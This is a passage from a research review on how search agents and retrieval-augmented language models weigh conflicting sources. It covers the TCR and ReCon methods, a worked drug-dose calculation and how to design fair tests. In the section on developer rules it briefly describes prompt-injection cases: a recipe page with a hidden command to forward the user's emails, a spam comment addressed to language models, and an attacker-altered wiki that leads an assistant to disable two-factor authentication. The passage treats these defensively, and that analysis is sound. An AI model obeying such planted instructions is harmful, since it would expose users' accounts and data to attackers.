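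The student model learns the teacher model's judgments about which sources are credible, whether or not they are justified. The copies were also identical, so a simple program could have deleted them, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. The study did not test whether a model trained this way would still count a rewritten press release twice, or discount a second witness who agrees with the first.

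### Giving the model explicit signals

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate component that looks for conflicts and passes its findings to the model. The system, TCR, computes three numbers, which measure whether the document is on the same subject as the question, whether it is factually consistent with the question, and how capable the model seems of answering alone. The first two come from a pair of text encoders trained on statements from Wikidata. Both encoders place paraphrases close together and unrelated statements far apart, but the subject encoder keeps contradictory statements close while the factual encoder separates them. A small network turns the three numbers into extra input that precedes the prompt, which adds only 0.3% to the model's number of weights.

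TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for prompting alone. That test used contradictory statements. In use, however, the formula compares the document with the question. A question such as "When does the library close?" makes no claim that a document could contradict, so it is unclear how the factual signal could show a conflict with the model's stored answer.

TCR's reported effect on overrides is also hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues state that TCR cut overrides by 29.3 points, but their results table gives TCR 61.9 and plain prompting 19.5 on a measure labelled as better when lower, which would mean TCR tripled them. The label is probably wrong, because they describe a fall in the same measure as damage when they remove one of the signals. If so, TCR improved both resistance to false documents and recovery from wrong stored answers. Recovery rose from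 42.4 to 69.2 for Llama-3-8B.

Models replaced their own answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the signal for whether the model can answer alone was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting memory above 0.7 and examining the document otherwise. As a fixed rule, this would protect a confident model from a hoax, but it would also stop the model from using a document to correct an outdated answer it is confident in.

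### Beyond short factual questions

Most of these results come from questions with one short answer, but some of the training carries over to questions that require combining several facts. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on both conflicts between documents and conflicts with stored knowledge. They argue that in ordinary reinforcement learning, whichever type produces larger advantages dominates training. Their method therefore detects the neglected type and gives it extra attempts, each of which restarts a failed answer at a point where the model's uncertainty jumped.

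| Method, on Qwen2.5-7B | Conflicts between documents | Conflicts with stored knowledge | Questions combining several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.4 | 74.2 | 29.6 |
| KCR, built for conflicts between documents | 82.2 | 74.6 | 35.0 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 31.4 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 40.2 |

The scores measure overlap with the right answer. The last column is for 2WikiMultiHopQA, which the models had not trained on, though they had trained on a similar set. The specialists did best on the conflicts they were built for, and ReCon matched or beat them on both types. On RAMDocs, where conflicts are more varied, ReCon's scores fell to 59.2 and 58.0, still ahead of GRPO's 57.2 and 49.2. Ma and colleagues don't separate overrides from refused updates, so it isn't clear which error their method reduced.

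Context-aware decoding works well for summaries, because a summary is judged by whether it matches the document. It raised LLaMA-30B's factual consistency score on news summaries from 76.8 to 87.8. Warnings and instructions to verify claims can be added to any prompt, and they reduced false conclusions in research reports but did not eliminate them. Re-ranking search results by date is just as widely applicable, but it depends on the dates being correct.

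Comparing confidence is much harder to extend to long reports because it keeps one whole answer and discards the other. A page about a library may have the right address but the wrong closing time, and a good report would use only the address. Training is also hard to extend. GRPO, Knowledgeable-R1 and ReCon all check a short answer against a known one, but rewarding a long report would require a grader that judges each claim separately. That grader would face the same conflicts between documents and stored knowledge as the model it was training.

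## What would a search agent need to trust sources well?

Prompts and training can make a model rely more or less on a supplied document, so developers first have to decide which behavior they want. Some want the model to follow the document, some want the answer most likely to be true, and some want the model to report the disagreement and let the user choose.

### Faithfulness, truth or disclosure

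The case for faithfulness is strongest when the document settles the matter. If an employee asks how much notice to give before taking leave, the firm's manual determines the answer, and knowledge of other firms is irrelevant. Faithfulness also lets the firm reliably change the assistant's answers by changing the manual. The argument is weaker for facts the firm doesn't control, such as how much a cleaning chemical must be diluted to be safe. If the manual's dilution table has a misprint, an assistant that follows it could recommend an unsafe mixture.

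Giving the more likely answer suits people who will act on a single answer and can't easily check it. For example, a visitor who asks when the library closes wants a single time. If the agent gives two times without indicating which is more likely, the visitor has to choose between them with less information about the sources than the agent has.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* that a model should notice a conflict, locate the passage that causes it, and give a separate answer from each source so that users can decide. This works best when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as which branch of the library they mean. But a model can't report a conflict that it misses. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly whether a passage contradicted what it knew, it caught 14% of the contradictions, and their best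 prompt raised this to 73%. Newer models probably do better, but giving separate answers would still mean presenting hoaxes alongside the truth.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, make the response depend on why the sources differ.

| Why the sources differ | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| They don't, beyond wording or detail | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer plainly |
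| Each answers part of the question | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarize each side neutrally |
| Some are outdated | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage? | Give the newest answer, and perhaps mention the older ones |
| Some are wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source |

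A search agent should therefore disclose the disagreement between sources when a question is contested, and give the likelier answer when the question has one right answer. Faithfulness to a given document is not an option here because the agent searched the open web for these questions, and no document there has the authority that a manual has within a firm.

A search agent has to work out for itself why sources seem to disagree, which can be difficult. Search extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 as the year when Toyota "first came", but the full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events in the company's history. An agent that read only the extracts would wrongly report that the sources disagreed.

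So all three goals require the agent to estimate what is true, even if it then answers from the manual. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, sensibly tells them to communicate uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does. An assistant can give the manual's dilution and add that it looks ten times too strong, but it needn't mention a hoax page it has good reason to dismiss.

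### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec gives web pages, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default, so a model must treat any instructions inside them as information. Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, such as developers and users. A web page is not a principal, so under that definition its instructions carry no weight of their own.

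These rules cover which instructions a model should follow, not which claims it should believe. A recipe page with a hidden command to forward the user's emails may still list the right ingredients. The BBC's hot-dog page misled chatbots with a false claim, without giving them any command. OpenAI writes that "a random web page should not be trusted at all", but it is discussing instructions. A model that applied this to facts as well would have little reason to search.

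Factual claims and instructions can be hard to separate. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model has to decide whether a blog comment advertising a digital coin is spam. The comment includes a note to language models stating that it is "definitely not spam". The note makes a factual claim, but its purpose is to control the model, and the model should give it no weight. In another example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, which an attacker has altered. The user has given the page authority but presumably meant the genuine version, so the assistant should stop and ask before it turns off two-factor authentication.

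OpenAI's advice on belief is more general. Models should answer factual questions from reliable sources, and if they lack confidence they should look for more information, hedge or say they can't answer confidently. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't determine how likely an answer must be to be right before the model gives it, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

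One of OpenAI's examples shows how easily a conflict between sources can be misread. When asked for the population of Paraguay, a model should search and report about 6.97 million, a January 2025 estimate from the website Worldometer. OpenAI counts it as a violation to answer with the 2022 census figure of 6.11 million, which it considers probably out of date. But the estimate is 14% higher than the census figure, and no ordinary population grows that much in under three years. The two figures must differ for some other reason, and a careful answer would mention both.

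OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The second clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests to measure how closely the models follow it.

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic rely less on rules and generally prefer to cultivate judgement, because rigid rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also consider excessive caution as real a risk as harm or dishonesty, and don't want a model that hedges everything. A model that reported every minor discrepancy between web pages would be too cautious in this way.

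### What the agent has to keep track of

The odds rule requires the agent's confidence in its own answer and the reliability of the source. The agent should record its answer and confidence before it searches. If it records them after reading a page, the page will already have influenced its confidence, and the agent will count the same evidence twice.

That confidence should also depend on how recently the answer could have changed. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models, without documents, on medical advice that had been reversed. All were almost always right about reversals that were years old. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent questions may have been harder in other ways, but an agent that is equally sure of old and new advice is probably overconfident about the new advice.

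A search agent needs to judge a source's reliability separately for each topic. A shop's website is an excellent source for its opening hours but a poor one for whether it is the best shop in town, so a single score for the whole site would be wrong about both. For each claim, the agent also needs to record which search query found the page and where the page got the claim. Recording the claim's origin keeps the agent from counting copies as separate evidence.

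The agent needs to know the date the question is about and the period in which the claim holds, or at least the claim's publication date and any sign of a later change. It also needs some idea of how much harm an error could do, which it can't learn from the sources. It should check a claim about a drug more carefully for a user who is about to take the drug than for one who is asking for a quiz.

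The agent has to keep all of this attached to the claim when it summarizes its notes. Even then, it may use some of the information and neglect the rest. When Zhang and colleagues varied track records, evidence quality and evidence independence together, making the evidence independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7. GPT-6 Sol made full use of track records, which GPT-5.4 almost ignored.

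### A drug dose

Suppose someone asks an agent for the maximum daily dose of a drug. Before searching, the agent is 90% confident that the maximum is 20 mg. It then finds two health websites that give 30 mg in nearly the same words. Assume that the correct dose is either 20 mg or 30 mg, and that such sites are right about doses 80% of the time.

If the agent took the pages for independent sources, the odds of 30 mg would be (0.1/0.9) × 4 × 4 = 1.78, or a probability of 64%. An agent that gave the more likely answer would say 30 mg. But the shared wording suggests that one page copied the other, so the agent should count them as one source. The odds are then 0.44, and the probability of 30 mg is 31%.

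Whether the agent should answer 20 mg depends on how much harm or inconvenience each option could cause. Suppose the penalty is 100 for giving a dose that is too high and 20 for giving one that is too low. Reporting doubt has a penalty of 5, because the user has to ask a pharmacist. Looking up the drug's official label has a penalty of 1, and the label is right 98% of the time.

| Action | Expected cost |
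|---|---|
| Answer 30 mg | 69.2 |
| Answer 20 mg | 6.2 |
| Report doubt now | 5.0 |
| Check the label, then decide | 2.5 |

The agent should check the label. If the label gives 20 mg, the agent can be 99% sure and should answer 20 mg. If it gives 30 mg, the probability of 30 mg rises to 96%. Answering 30 mg then has an expected loss of 4.4, only slightly less than reporting doubt, so a small change in the assumptions would reverse the decision. If the agent can't find the label, it should report doubt, even though it considers 20 mg more than twice as likely as 30 mg. A useful report would say that 20 mg seems more likely, mention that two apparently related websites disagree, and advise the user to ask a pharmacist. If the loss from too low a dose were less than about 16 units, the agent should answer 20 mg even without the label.

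These figures for effort and harm are invented, and a real agent could estimate them only roughly. The ranking of the options is less likely to change than the figures themselves, though, because checking takes little effort and an overdose does serious harm.

The agent should also consider that neither figure is an error. The higher dose may apply to a different illness or age group, in which case the agent should give both doses and explain who each is for. Or the limit may have changed. If the label dates from 2023 and the two pages cite a change in 2026, the label can't confirm the current limit, and the agent should look for the regulator's announcement.

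### Judging sources by agreement

An agent could estimate the 80% reliability figure by checking how often a site agrees with what the agent already knows. This is partly reasonable, since a site that puts Paris in Italy is probably wrong about other things. But it makes the agent's own beliefs the standard, so a source that corrects the agent will look unreliable.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn found this bootstrapping problem in both models they compared. In the drug example, Bovens and Hartmann's model would cut the site's expected reliability from 80% to 62% because the site gave 30 mg, even if 30 mg is the right dose.

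Judging sources by how often they agree with the agent works even less well when the agent and a source share errors. Suppose an agent is right on 80 of 100 questions with two possible answers. One site is right on 90, and its errors are independent of the agent's. They will agree on 74 questions, 72 where both are right and 2 where both are wrong. A second site is right on only 70, but it repeats all 20 of the agent's mistakes, perhaps because the agent learned them from it. They will agree on 90, so the agent would rate the less accurate site much higher.

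Comparing several sources with each other can help. If three sources make independent errors and each is right more than half the time, their rates of agreement reveal how reliable they are, with no answer key. Let r₁ be the reliability of the first source and A₁₂ the share of questions on which the first two agree. With two possible answers per question,

$$(2r_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

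If three independent sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the pairs will agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, and the formula recovers the 90% from those three agreement rates. But it fails if the sources copy each other. If the second and third sources are instead two copies of a site that is right 70% of the time, the formula gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the 90% source an accuracy of only 66%. An agent that compares sources this way must already know which ones are independent.

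A track record avoids this circularity if the checks come from outside the agent. For example, someone could go to the library at four o'clock and see whether it is open. The agent still has to trust whoever did the checking, but it depends on a few registers, measurements and direct observations instead of its own beliefs about everything.

Judging a source by its track record takes more data than agents usually have. Seven correct reports out of eight are compatible with a true reliability anywhere from about 53% to 98%. Estimating a reliability near 80% to within ten points takes around 60 checks, and the agent would need that many for each topic. A dishonest publisher can also build a good record with accurate weather reports and then lie about a product, so a record from topics where a source has no reason to lie may be of little use on topics where it does.

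Looking for evidence that settles a question may be easier than rating every source. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that did so, 11 of their 13 models chose the right answer at least 96% of the time, including several that had ignored the sources' histories. The other two were very small and often gave no valid answer.

### A fair test

A fair test would measure how often an agent abandons a correct answer because of a wrong document, and how often it keeps a wrong answer despite a correct document. It would pair right and wrong documents of similar quality for the same questions, including some that the agent gets wrong on its own. It should let the agent search further or report doubt, but lower the score for both. Otherwise an agent that always reported doubt would never be counted as misled by a false page.

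False pages should be about as common as they are in practice, but that rate is hard to establish. Cattan and colleagues collected the top Google results for 458 questions and had experts label any conflicts. Misinformation was involved in 5 questions (1%) and outdated pages in 62 (14%). They chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these shares don't describe searches in general. The labels would also miss a falsehood that every result repeated, because the results wouldn't conflict.

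At a rate of 1%, a test needs 10,000 questions to include 100 with false pages. Smaller tests can mislead. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reuses this collection to test programs that identify the type of conflict, but only 4 of its 406 test questions involve misinformation, so a program that never recognized misinformation could still score 99%.

A cheaper design is to include many false pages and adjust the results afterwards. If false pages affect a share f of questions, overall accuracy is

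$$(1-f)\,a_{\text{right}} + f\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two values of a are the agent's accuracy with right and wrong pages. Suppose one agent scores 95% with right pages and 40% with wrong ones, while a more sceptical agent scores 88% and 80%. The first is better overall until wrong pages affect about 15% of questions. Researchers should publish both figures, so that a hospital and a shopping site can each apply their own value of f. The adjustment fails if an agent notices that the test is full of false pages and becomes more suspicious, so at least one run should use a realistic mixture.

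Testers should also ask the agent how confident it is and compare its answer with the outcome. OpenAI's models avoid percentages by default, so testers would have to request them. A standard measure is the Brier score, (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and an agent gets the lowest average score by stating its true probability of being right. An agent that is right 69% of the time averages 0.21 if it states 69% and 0.28 if it states 95%. Asking for confidence before and after the agent reads a page would show whether a bad result came from overconfidence in stored knowledge or from misplaced trust in the page.

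Grading errors could hide the differences that such a test is meant to detect. Ahmed and colleagues had two doctoral students label 200 answers as current, superseded or unclear, and the students initially agreed on only 76% of them. After a third person settled the disagreements, the study's automatic grader matched 92.5% of the final labels. If false pages affect 1% of questions, a grader that is wrong on 7.5% makes far more mistakes than the false pages could cause. People should therefore check the answers that changed after the agent read a page, because these include every override and every accepted correction.
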